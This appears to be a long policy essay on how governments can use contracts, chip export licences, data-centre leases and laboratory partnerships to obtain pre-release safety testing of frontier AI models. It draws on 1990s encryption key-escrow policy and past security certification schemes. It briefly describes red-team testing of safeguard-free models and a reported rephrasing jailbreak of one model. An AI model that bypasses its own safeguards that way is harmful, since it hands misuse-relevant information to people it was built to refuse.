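# Government purchasing, chip export licences and compute contracts as leverage for AI safety testing

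## How a government can bargain for safety testing without regulating

Governments can influence how companies build and release advanced AI in two broad ways. They can regulate by making a rule that every developer must follow, or they can bargain by offering a company something it wants, such as a contract, an export licence, land for a data centre or the help of government scientists, and asking for something in return. The US government was already bargaining this way in the 1990s, when it used purchases and export licences to try to gain access to encryption keys. Most recent cases are also American, because the largest buyer, the licensing authority for the most important chips and most of the leading developers are in the United States.

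A government may ask for three different things. It may want access to a model to test it. It may want better security for chips or for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Or it may want the model itself to behave more safely. A developer can meet one of these requests without meeting the others, for instance by submitting a model for testing and then releasing it unchanged. A buyer can also use its bargaining power to loosen safeguards. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began over limits on use that the company wanted to keep.

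### What a safety test needs, and why developers hold it back

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anyone with an account can question one, but the answers reveal little about what it could do for someone determined to misuse it, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch others. A tester who receives a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon or these safeguards blocked the answer. Serious testing therefore requires both a version without the safeguards, to measure capability, and the ordinary version, to see how easily the safeguards can be bypassed. Whatever a developer lets an outside tester use is usually called model access.

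Testers also need time before release. Once a model is on sale, a bad test result may come too late to prevent harm, and nobody can recall weights that the developer has published. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before other trusted partners receive it. A model is covered if the government has found, using a classified benchmark, that it has advanced cyber capabilities.

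Some tests require secret information. For example, someone has to know the right answer to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design is correct, and few people at an AI company are legally allowed to know it.

In the United States the main civilian tester is a centre inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Commerce Department is now making that change in its communications. NIST's official page now calls the centre the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though CAISI remains the familiar abbreviation. The centre's staff make voluntary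 agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, and NIST lists joint evaluations by the two bodies.

Developers have reasons to limit how much of this they offer. Delaying a release costs them sales while rivals ship. A model without safeguards is dangerous to lend, and each outside copy is another that could be stolen. In the essay *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, procurement law specialist Tillipman (2026) describes two industry objections to a draft of the June order: that it would slow American developers in their race with China, and that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime.

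An unwelcome finding can also cost a developer a lot of money. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) described how researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had reportedly got the company's newly released Fable model to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. The finding led to a government order against Anthropic, and Fortune suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate before its next release for fear of losing billions in revenue the same way. Amazon's researchers tested Fable after its release, but a developer that expects such consequences has little reason to invite testers in earlier unless it gets something in return.

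### Four levers and their legal instruments

The most straightforward way for a government to bargain for safety testing is to require it in the contracts it signs when buying AI. In the US, these contracts normally follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rulebook for agency buying. Agencies can also use an "other transaction agreement", a contract outside that rulebook whose terms the two sides largely negotiate. Either way, the duty to test comes from the contract, so it doesn't apply to a developer that sells nothing to the government, directly or through others, whereas a licensing law would cover every developer.

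Purchasing is a faster route than regulation. As Tillipman points out, agencies can write a preference into solicitations, scoring and contract terms without waiting for a statute or a government-wide rule. The June order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, and Tillipman thinks the disclaimer can be sincere because the government can use purchasing to compel companies instead. But outsiders have trouble even finding terms scattered across thousands of contracts, whereas anyone can read a regulation and many can challenge it in court.

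The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues chip export licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Export licensing is itself regulation, because nobody may ship a controlled chip to a restricted destination without permission, even if they want no dealings with the government. It is also a bargaining lever, because officials have discretion over individual applications and can grant permission in exchange for conduct that has little to do with the shipment, such as an investment or a promise to let government testers examine a model. A duty that an exporter or buyer accepts in exchange for a licence is called a licence condition.

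The applicant for a chip export licence is usually a chip maker or a foreign data-centre owner, and the developer whose model will run on the chips may have no part in the talks. Conditions about guarding chips therefore suit these talks better than conditions about testing models. The licence may also not cover remote access, where someone uses chips in a distant data centre over a network without importing them.

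Cloud and data-centre deals take several legal forms, depending on who owns the land and the computers. An agency that rents computing from a company signs a service contract. A company that builds on federal land signs a lease, and the Energy Department and the military departments each have statutory power to lease out land they do not currently need. When the government lends time on its own computers, it signs a user agreement. Lease terms bind only the tenant, and a developer that dislikes them can build on private land.

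National laboratory partnerships often use a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress created in the 1980s to bring federal research into commercial use. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay its partner, while the partner may contribute money, people and technology. A CRADA offers an AI developer expertise, including classified expertise, and some privacy, since the laboratory can withhold results from public release for up to five years. CAISI has also signed a CRADA with the non-profit OpenMined. Because CRADAs are voluntary, the government gets only what the developer thinks is worth trading.

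### How a condition enters a purchase

An agency buying an AI assistant for its staff could use its solicitation, the document that invites bids, to encourage safety testing in two ways. It could make testing a minimum condition by accepting only models that CAISI has tested before release. A supplier that does not meet this condition would be ineligible, however good or cheap its product. Or the agency could make testing an evaluation advantage by scoring bids out of 100 and giving 5 of the points for testing. A bidder with an untested model and 82 points would then lose to a rival that earns 80 points on everything else and 5 for testing.

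Tillipman thinks the softer form can do more at first, because bidders adjust to it before anyone announces a mandate, and an agency can later make it a minimum condition. Some of the arrangements for this already exist. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies. The memorandum is meant to support evaluation at the point of purchase for USAi, the GSA's platform for trying out and adopting AI.

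A contract condition can also reach firms that didn't sign the contract, through flow-down, the passing of a contract duty to subcontractors and upstream suppliers. The Energy Department's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI principles", which concerns political neutrality, not safety testing, flows down to subcontractors at every tier. Even where no clause requires it, the main contractor has a motive to pass duties on. It certifies to the government that it complies, and if a supplier's failure makes a material certification false, the contractor may be liable under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government. It will therefore write the duty into its own terms with the model developer, who may then be bound by the government's condition without having signed a government contract.

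### The size of federal AI spending

Flow-down matters because little of the money goes straight to the developers of frontier models. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and effective dates from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated, or committed to pay, $7.2 billion under these contracts. The potential value, if agencies took up every option and order, was $91.8 billion, and the Defense Department accounted for 98.9 per cent of that. A companion article, *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza), lists the firms that dominate the total: Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC. These are mostly contractors that assemble systems for agencies.

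Such counts are rough because a keyword search misses contracts that describe their AI in other words. The same team found only $675 million in obligations for January 2022 to September 2023, and some of the apparent growth may reflect wider use of the label. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) put obligations for those three fiscal years at $5.6 billion, with growth of just 6 per cent. Still, the larger keyword total averages a little under $3 billion a year, not far from GovWin's average of a little under $2 billion.

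Either figure is tiny compared with total federal purchasing, which was about $793 billion in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026). Bloomberg Government projects that the total will pass $1 trillion in fiscal 2026, as quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026).

Federal spending on AI is also small compared with the developers' own sales. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is more than twice what all federal agencies obligated to all AI vendors over two and a half years.

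### A simple model of the bargain

Let V be the value of the deal to the firm, c the cost of meeting the condition, and W the value of walking away. The firm accepts when

V − c > W.

W is zero if refusing leaves the firm no better or worse off. It is positive if the firm can use the same staff and computers to work for someone else, which is plausible for a developer short of computing capacity. It is negative if refusing causes the firm losses elsewhere.

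In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year other transaction agreement with a ceiling of $200 million. Minevich (2026), in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, calls it a $200 million contract, but a ceiling is the most the buyer may pay and does not guarantee any payment. If the Pentagon pays the full amount, V is $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. V is about 0.15 per cent of that yearly figure, and at the same rate the company takes in the entire two-year ceiling in about 26 hours.

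The government had more leverage when the two sides signed. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and $100 million a year was about 1.8 per cent of sales at that rate. As revenue grew, that fixed sum's share of sales fell by more than nine-tenths in twelve months.

Suppose instead that the condition is a 30-day wait before a new model goes on sale. Anthropic earns about $5.5 billion in 30 days. Only part of this is at stake, because existing models keep selling during the wait. But if the delay costs Anthropic more than 1.8 per cent of the $5.5 billion, c exceeds the $100 million and the company should refuse. On these numbers, an agency cannot buy much delay with a contract of this size.

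A government can demand more from a firm if other customers would follow it in cutting ties. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts on security grounds. The company sued, and The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports what its executives told the court. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone, and "multiple billions" across the whole business once other customers reacted. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said the finding had disrupted negotiations with financial institutions, together worth roughly $180 million, and that a financial technology customer had halved a $10 million contract.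 If "multiple billions" means $3 billion, then W is minus $3 billion, and the firm should accept any condition that costs less than $3.1 billion, which is 31 times the limit for the same contract when no other customers react.

These estimates came from a litigant that needed to show harm, and other evidence suggests smaller losses. Semafor reported that Anthropic itself insisted the designation would have little impact on its business. In March Fortune (2026) quoted Microsoft as saying that it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. According to company figures collected by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic's run-rate revenue (a recent month's sales scaled up to a year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. However, a court had temporarily blocked the designation by June, so this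 growth can't be used to estimate what a lasting exclusion would cost. In October Anthropic was still warning investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), though companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. A government that could ease or obstruct even a small part of that spending would have far more leverage than a $200 million agreement gives it, provided that the developer could not easily do without federal land and federal permission.

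The government's threat to walk away is credible only if it can do without the firm, which depends on how good the next-best model is and how hard it would be to switch. The military had built Claude deeply into its systems and used it in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and an analyst cited by Semafor expected its removal to be "painful". Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, expected minimal effects because it didn't rely on a single supplier of language models.

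Low prices can weaken the government's bargaining position. In August 2025 the GSA arranged for agencies to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for $1 each, and Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warned that the government could come to rely on the two companies. An agency that pays $1 can't put much pressure on a company by withholding payment, and the product becomes harder to give up as staff build their work around it.

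A government may still carry out a threat at a loss to itself in order to influence how others deal with it. Tillipman observes that by the time of the June order, every other frontier developer had seen what happened to Anthropic after its defiance, and OpenAI promised within days to give early access to its covered models. Tillipman attributes this partly to fear of exclusion, but also notes that a company that joins a voluntary scheme helps write its terms and gains an argument against a compulsory one. The industry had also bargained over c. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, but this was cut to 30 after technology leaders reportedly called the White House to object.

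## Encryption in the 1990s: purchases and export licences in exchange for access to keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. For most of the twentieth century, armies and intelligence services had the best methods almost to themselves. By the early 1990s, American companies were building strong encryption into telephones and software, and the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) feared that wiretaps would stop working. No US law prevented anyone from making or using encryption within the country, and the Clinton administration said it did not intend to restrict domestic use. Instead, it tried to bargain with manufacturers, offering government purchases and permission to export in exchange for a way to read encrypted messages.

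### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls to anyone with the same box. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a public method with a 56-bit key. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried criminals would buy the device, so the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement for DES that the government could unlock. AT&T agreed to switch to it and recalled the DES models, and the government agreed to buy a large number of the new ones.

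In a briefing for the White House, the FBI's director proposed buying 9,000 devices for $9 million (Sessions, 1993). That was nearly as many as the 10,000 AT&T expected to have made in its first production run by April 1993. The most likely source of money was a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets, which officials could redirect after giving the congressional appropriations committees 15 days' notice.

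The replacement was the Clipper chip. Its cipher, Skipjack, was classified and had an 80-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper trying every key would face about 16 million times as many as with DES. The government's way in worked as follows:

1. When the chip was made, the government gave it a serial number and a secret "unit key". It split the unit key into two parts and deposited them with two separate agencies. This arrangement is called key escrow.
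2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh session key, which encrypted the conversation.
3. Each chip sent the other a "law enforcement access field" containing its serial number and a copy of the session key, encrypted with its unit key. A further key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole field. A chip would not decrypt the call until it had received a valid field.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap recorded the call and the field, opened the field with the common key, and took the serial number to the two agencies.
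5. The two parts together gave police the unit key, which unlocked the session key, which unlocked the call.

The administration presented the scheme as voluntary. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced that the Attorney General would soon buy several thousand devices to demonstrate the technology. Ten months later the Commerce Secretary approved the design as a voluntary federal standard, which allowed agencies to buy the chip for telephones and modems. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) also named NIST and a division of the Treasury to hold the keys, and promised procedures for exporting Clipper products to most countries, while other advanced encryption devices would remain restricted.

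An encrypting telephone is useful only if the person at the other end has a compatible one, so large government purchases might have given contractors and others who called agencies a reason to buy the same model. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that officials hoped their purchases would lead to widespread use of the chip. NIST asked for public comments on the plan and received 320, of which two were favourable. Commenters distrusted the government with the keys and objected that the chip was expensive and available from only one supplier.

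In 1994 Blaze tested a newer device with the same escrow mechanism, which the NSA had given him, agreeing that he could publish what he learned. He found that the chip's check on incoming access fields was weak. A user could make a false field that the other chip would accept but that was useless to a wiretapper, and so get Skipjack's full protection without giving the government access. NIST (1994) replied that the scheme still met its basic design objective of secure communications that police could lawfully tap. That may have been true for ordinary callers, who had no reason to tamper with the device, but the government wanted escrow because of people who would tamper with it.

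Sales were poor, and AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the chip. Blaze writes in a photograph caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. The purchase got AT&T to take a device without escrow off the market, but it didn't persuade other buyers to want one with escrow.

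### Export licences for a promise of key recovery

The government had more power over exports. Until late 1996 it classed most encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. According to Kehl and colleagues, officials in 1994 refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. Some large firms made a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but many companies could not afford to make two versions and sold the weak one at home too. The export rules therefore reduced security for domestic customers, even though the law let them use any encryption they liked.

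After Clipper failed, the administration turned to software and allowed private companies to hold the keys. By 1996 it was calling this "key recovery" and offering exporters a trade, on terms set out in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The bureau, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, took over export controls on civilian encryption from the State Department that December.

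Under the new rule, a manufacturer could export 56-bit products without key recovery from January 1997 until the end of 1998. In exchange, it had to submit the product for a single review and file a plan for developing, producing or marketing products with recovery. The bureau would judge the company's good faith by factors such as the scale of its research and how soon it would name someone to hold the keys. Permission lasted six months at a time, and renewal depended on meeting the plan's milestones. After 1998, the company could supply more of the 56-bit products without recovery only to existing customers.

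Export rules were looser for products that already had key recovery. After a single review, a company with an approved key holder could export such products to all but seven countries, whatever the key length. The bureau counted a product as having key recovery only if officials with legal authority could obtain the readable text without the user's cooperation or knowledge.

Within about eight months, 37 companies had filed plans. The Commerce Department had approved 32 and rejected none. Only eight companies had submitted key-recovery products for review, and the department had cleared three of the products. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, said it had already developed compliant software (Washington Technology, 1997). Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had promised to develop some as part of its export deal, and 12 other applicants had promised to add key recovery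 after 1998.

This gap between plans and products is unsurprising given the terms. In the simple bargaining model, V was two years of foreign sales, and c, at the time of filing, was little more than the cost of writing a plan. The larger cost would come later, when the company had to sell a product that gave the government access. A company could sensibly accept the offer even if it doubted it would ever sell such a product.

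It is hard to establish whether the companies meant to deliver. Eleven of them, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed a "key-recovery alliance" in October 1996, and it grew to more than fifty. Jarvis and Martin interviewed Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA's data security business, for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. He recalled that some members only wanted to avoid rebuffing the government, while others wanted to help. Bidzos attacked key recovery in the New York Times in September 1997, while his company belonged to the alliance.

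The government began to give way before the two years were up. In May 1997 it announced that banks could supply customers worldwide with home-banking software of any key length. In September 1998 Vice President Gore announced that exporters of 56-bit products would no longer need a key-recovery plan, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's annual report on *Encryption*. The bureau issued the rule putting this into effect on December 31, 1998, the last day of the two-year period, when companies were supposed to need key recovery to win new foreign customers. The rule abolished both the plans and the six-month progress reviews.

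In September 1999 the administration said it would allow exports of encryption with any key length, after a technical review, to most users outside countries it classed as terrorist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The Commerce Department issued its final rules in January 2000, according to the same service's *Encryption Technology*, and key recovery was no longer a condition of export.

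### Why the government gave up

Jarvis and Martin asked 11 people who had taken part this question, including former officials, a software executive and privacy campaigners. Most gave great weight to the industry's warning that foreigners would not buy American products that the US government could unlock. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's working group on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, saw no single cause but said everyone understood that the scheme couldn't work if companies didn't want it to. The sample is small, the interviews took place more than twenty years later, and the interviewees had reputations at stake. Still, McConnell was well placed to know which arguments reached senior officials.

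The warning may have been exaggerated. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He thought escrow might have sold if, say, Turkey had held the keys for products sold in Turkey. The Bureau of Export Administration also had doubts. It cited a 1997 survey that counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 American ones, but argued that American products were generally better and their dominance was not seriously threatened. Kehl and colleagues, however, cite a 1998 forecast that export controls would cost American business between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody had a reliable estimate.

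Customers abroad had good reason to be wary of escrowed products, which might expose their messages to a foreign government. The administration hoped that other countries would adopt compatible systems, which would have left buyers with no alternative. But in 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission openly rejected it.

Accounts differ more sharply on the importance of free software. Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad despite the export rules. Jarvis and Martin conclude that it mattered little, because it was too hard for most people to use and McConnell remembered it as "background noise". In a blog post written under the Bush administration, Blaze argued that technology had doomed the controls, because ordinary computers could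 now encrypt about as fast as expensive special chips and the growing internet needed cheap security. These accounts could both be right, since PGP itself may not have worried officials even though the ease of writing encryption software made foreign competitors a plausible threat.

Blaze also wrote in that post that the government dropped Clipper because of its technical flaws. By 2011 he had a more modest view of his part and thought key escrow would probably have failed even if the mechanism had been sound. His finding may have hastened the chip's end, but the government pursued key recovery for years afterwards.

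The courts probably mattered less. In 1996 a federal judge in California held that encryption source code was speech under the First Amendment, and later that the export rules unconstitutionally restrained it. A judge in Washington dismissed a similar challenge. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, considered the rulings the main cause of the government's retreat, but McConnell said that policy papers for the President and senior officials never mentioned them as a significant factor. The appeals were also unfinished when the retreat began. Congress held hearings but passed none of the competing bills.

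Demand was weak because government access to keys made the product worse for its buyers. Clipper required special hardware when software could do the job for almost nothing. Any escrow system also needs a store of keys, which is an attractive target for thieves and spies. A company may want a spare key in case an employee loses one, and the administration advertised key recovery on that basis. But few customers would pay extra to let a government read their messages without their knowledge.

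A government can't easily compensate a company for that kind of damage. If a firm sells $200 million of software abroad each year and key recovery drives away a tenth of its customers, it loses $20 million in annual sales. A single order like the one planned for AT&T would not cover the first six months of losses, and a more successful firm would lose even more. Other purchasing conditions, such as a security certification, can make a product more attractive to private buyers, whose purchases then cover part of the cost of meeting the condition.

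The government may also have needed the keys less than it claimed. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and publicly defended Clipper, later said that the bureau had not had much trouble with encryption. Blaze notes that in 2010, a decade after the controls ended, police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 reported wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence.

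### How far the comparison with AI holds

The case against using this history as a guide to AI testing is strong. A government tester who examines a model before release installs nothing in it. The customer gets the same model, perhaps a few weeks later, and the tester gains no access to the customer's conversations. Foreign buyers therefore have much less reason to choose a rival than they had with escrowed encryption. Testing is still a burden on the developer, but it does not have to be repeated for every sale.

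Chips also give a government more leverage than encryption did. One programmer could write an encryption program, and anyone with an internet connection could copy it across a border. The most advanced AI chips come from very few factories and cannot be copied this way, so a refused export licence is harder to get around. Present chip licences therefore give officials leverage over people who need to buy chips, but a developer that already has enough computing power may not care.

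There are also reasons to think the comparison holds. Testing can lead to demands that do change the product, and since the order over Fable, developers have had reason to take that risk into account. Critics of Clipper feared that a voluntary scheme was the first step towards banning other encryption, much as some in the AI industry fear that voluntary review will become licensing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them as easily as they copied PGP.

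Chip makers can also warn, correctly or not, that strict conditions will send their customers to competitors abroad, as software companies warned in the 1990s. Officials accepted the software companies' warning before anyone had reliably measured the losses, partly because, as Baker put it, "Nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

On balance, the encryption case is a good guide to conditions that stay in a product after sale, but not to requests for early access. A tracking feature in an exported chip or a requirement to report users' conversations to a government would give customers the same reason to buy elsewhere that key recovery did. The 1996 offer also let companies sell abroad for two years before they owed the government a finished product, a fault unrelated to product quality. In AI testing, officials could avoid this fault by granting a licence or paying for a contract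 only after testers had received the model, including the version without safeguards.

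## Purchasing conditions before AI: security, accessibility and green building

Unlike key escrow, most purchasing conditions require something other buyers may also want, such as a secure computer or an office that uses less energy. American governments have set such conditions for decades, long enough to show whether suppliers complied, whether the products improved and whether private buyers followed.

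### The Orange Book

By 1970 the US military wanted computers that could hold secret files while people without clearance used the same machine. It first paid researchers and contractors to design them, and later decided to grade products that companies were already selling. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is an insider's account by Lipner, who reviewed the grading criteria before publication and later led Microsoft's work on secure software development.

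The National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA, published the criteria in 1983 in a volume known as the Orange Book. Teams of government employees and staff from federally funded research centres examined each product and assigned it to a class. The classes ran from C1, the lowest that needed an evaluation, through C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In a C2 system, users controlled who could read their files, and the system logged what they did. From B1 upwards, every file carried a label such as Secret, and the system stopped anyone without clearance from reading it, even if the file's owner had given them permission. A1 required a formally verified design.

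The criteria were public, but suppliers still struggled to predict their grades. A 1982 draft listed RACF, an IBM security product, as an example of class C2. Two years later the evaluators put it in C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file would contain no data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the computer too much, though a competing product included it and earned a C2.

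Other disputes were about the meaning of phrases such as "named objects", which the authors understood from years of working together but the evaluators had to interpret for themselves. A 1988 entry in the online forum shared by evaluators and suppliers defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded design documents that the criteria did not require for the lower classes, so suppliers hired people to write papers whose only purpose was to satisfy the evaluators.

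The center completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions. Only 15 were at B2 or above, the classes its staff cared about most. Few customers wanted such systems. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security product in 1990 for lack of a market, and IBM gave its B2 system away to a consulting firm. Commercial buyers had no use for the labels, and a labelled email system proved almost unusable in a Navy experiment.

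Purchasing rules had more effect on the lower security classes. In 1987 a federal committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, a policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". The center averaged fewer than three evaluations a year up to 1990 and seven a year from 1991 to 1998, with a peak of 17 in 1994. Because most suppliers submitted their standard operating systems, agencies could hardly buy one that had not been evaluated.

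It's doubtful that certification made the government's computers safer. In the late 1990s people began looking for flaws in commercial software, and Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. He leaves open whether suppliers would have added the C2 features anyway. Lipner spent much of his career on the suppliers' side, but the government reached a similar view. In 2014 the American evaluation scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

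By then an international system, the Common Criteria, had replaced the Orange Book. Accredited laboratories now test products, and a national body reviews their work. *SoK* (2026), written by an evaluator from one of these laboratories, notes that certification still determines what US agencies may buy for national security systems. It also lists serious flaws that researchers found in products certified at high levels, including ROCA, which let attackers work out secret keys from public ones. *sec-certs* (2023) reports that it is hard even to tell which certified products a newly discovered flaw affects, because the certificates are long documents with no standard format.

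Certification may still be useful despite these discoveries. Researchers have good reason to look hardest at products that claim to be secure, and nobody knows how many flaws they would have had without evaluation.

### Laboratory tests of encryption

Tests of encryption products have produced better evidence of improvement. Federal agencies must use cryptographic modules (the components that encrypt data and manage keys) that meet the FIPS 140 standard. Accredited private laboratories test the modules, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart certify them. A single certified module may be used in hundreds of products. Certification is a minimum condition because data encrypted by an uncertified module counts as unprotected, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020).

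Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reported that 80 of 164 cryptographic modules arrived at the testing laboratories with flaws in physical security, key management or random number generation. In 2011 NIST's *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* put the share of modules with flaws at 61 per cent and said that suppliers had corrected the flaws during testing. By then the programme had issued 1,572 certificates to more than 350 suppliers.

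This is direct evidence that a purchasing condition improved what the government bought. NIST went further, saying that without the programme, agencies would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. That estimate assumes suppliers would have found none of the faults themselves, but some may have submitted unfinished work because they knew a laboratory would check it.

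FIPS testing probably worked better than the Orange Book because it covered something narrower. An encryption method has a correct output for every input, so a laboratory can run a module on inputs with known outputs and compare the results. Orange Book evaluators had to assess whole operating systems, for which they had no comparable set of correct answers.

But testing is slow, especially under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certification can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. In a conference presentation, Lawlor (2025), of the testing company Lightship Security, counted 236 modules at the government's review stage in September 2025 and another 243 in laboratories. He estimated that about 15 people ran the whole programme, and relayed a forecast that the queue would be gone by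 mid-2026.

FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, counted 285 cryptographic modules in review and 234 in laboratories that July. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the pace of software releases, and describe a NIST project to automate some of the work.

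The backlog weakened the rule. NIST had announced that certificates under the previous version of the standard would lose their active status on September 21, 2026. FedRAMP told cloud suppliers whose new modules were still awaiting certification that they could keep using the old ones or switch to the new ones early. It said they should record either choice as a risk. Switching early puts uncertified encryption into service, which the rule is meant to prevent.

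An AI test can't take 18 months, because developers release new frontier models every few months and the tested model would be out of date before the result arrived. The June 2026 order allows 30 days, which fits that pace better, but only if the testers have enough staff to start at once.

### Cloud services: from guidance to law

FedRAMP began in 2011 as guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies. OMB told agencies how to approve cloud services using a shared security assessment, so that each would not have to repeat the work. According to Tillipman, FedRAMP quickly became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Tillipman expects voluntary AI testing to develop the same way.

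Agencies began to insist on a certificate from the shared assessment before the law required one. Few of them could judge the security of a cloud service themselves, and the certificate gave officials some protection from blame if a service they had chosen was breached.

### Defence suppliers: from self-attestation to inspection and back

The Pentagon had more difficulty with its own suppliers. A 2010 executive order set common rules for sensitive but unclassified government information, and the Pentagon later wrote cybersecurity duties into its contracts. Schoemaker (2024) recounts in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* that suppliers at first only had to attest that they complied. Self-attestation is an obvious place to start because it is cheap for suppliers and the government doesn't have to hire or accredit inspectors.

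In 2019 auditors examined nine contractors and found that they were not meeting many of the required security controls, including some of the most basic. The sample was small, but the finding matters because the rules had relied on these firms to vouch for their own compliance.

That year the Pentagon established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The original plan would have required most suppliers to undergo an on-site inspection before they could win a contract. Suppliers and some agencies objected to the burden, and a revised plan cut the number of suppliers needing an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085. The government estimated that an audit and certification would cost a company about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment, not counting the cost of the security measures themselves. It expected assessments across all suppliers to cost about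 $4 billion a year.

Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that about 35 per cent of defence suppliers would need an outside assessment every three years. The first phase of CMMC, mostly self-assessments, began on November 10, 2025, according to *Phased Implementation of CMMC Requirements Has Begun!* (2025) from the U.S. Department of War, the name the Defense Department now uses. Outside assessments were to become compulsory for many contracts on November 10, 2026.

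About six months before the deadline, far too few companies were certified. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026) reported the count. Infonaligy writes for companies preparing for certification and had a reason to sound alarmed, but even if its count were well off, the shortfall would still be large. Not every company would have needed its certificate on the first day, since the duty applied as contracts came up for award, but even a tenth of them would have been more than seven times the number that had passed. With renewal every three years, assessors would eventually have to complete about 25,500 assessments a year.

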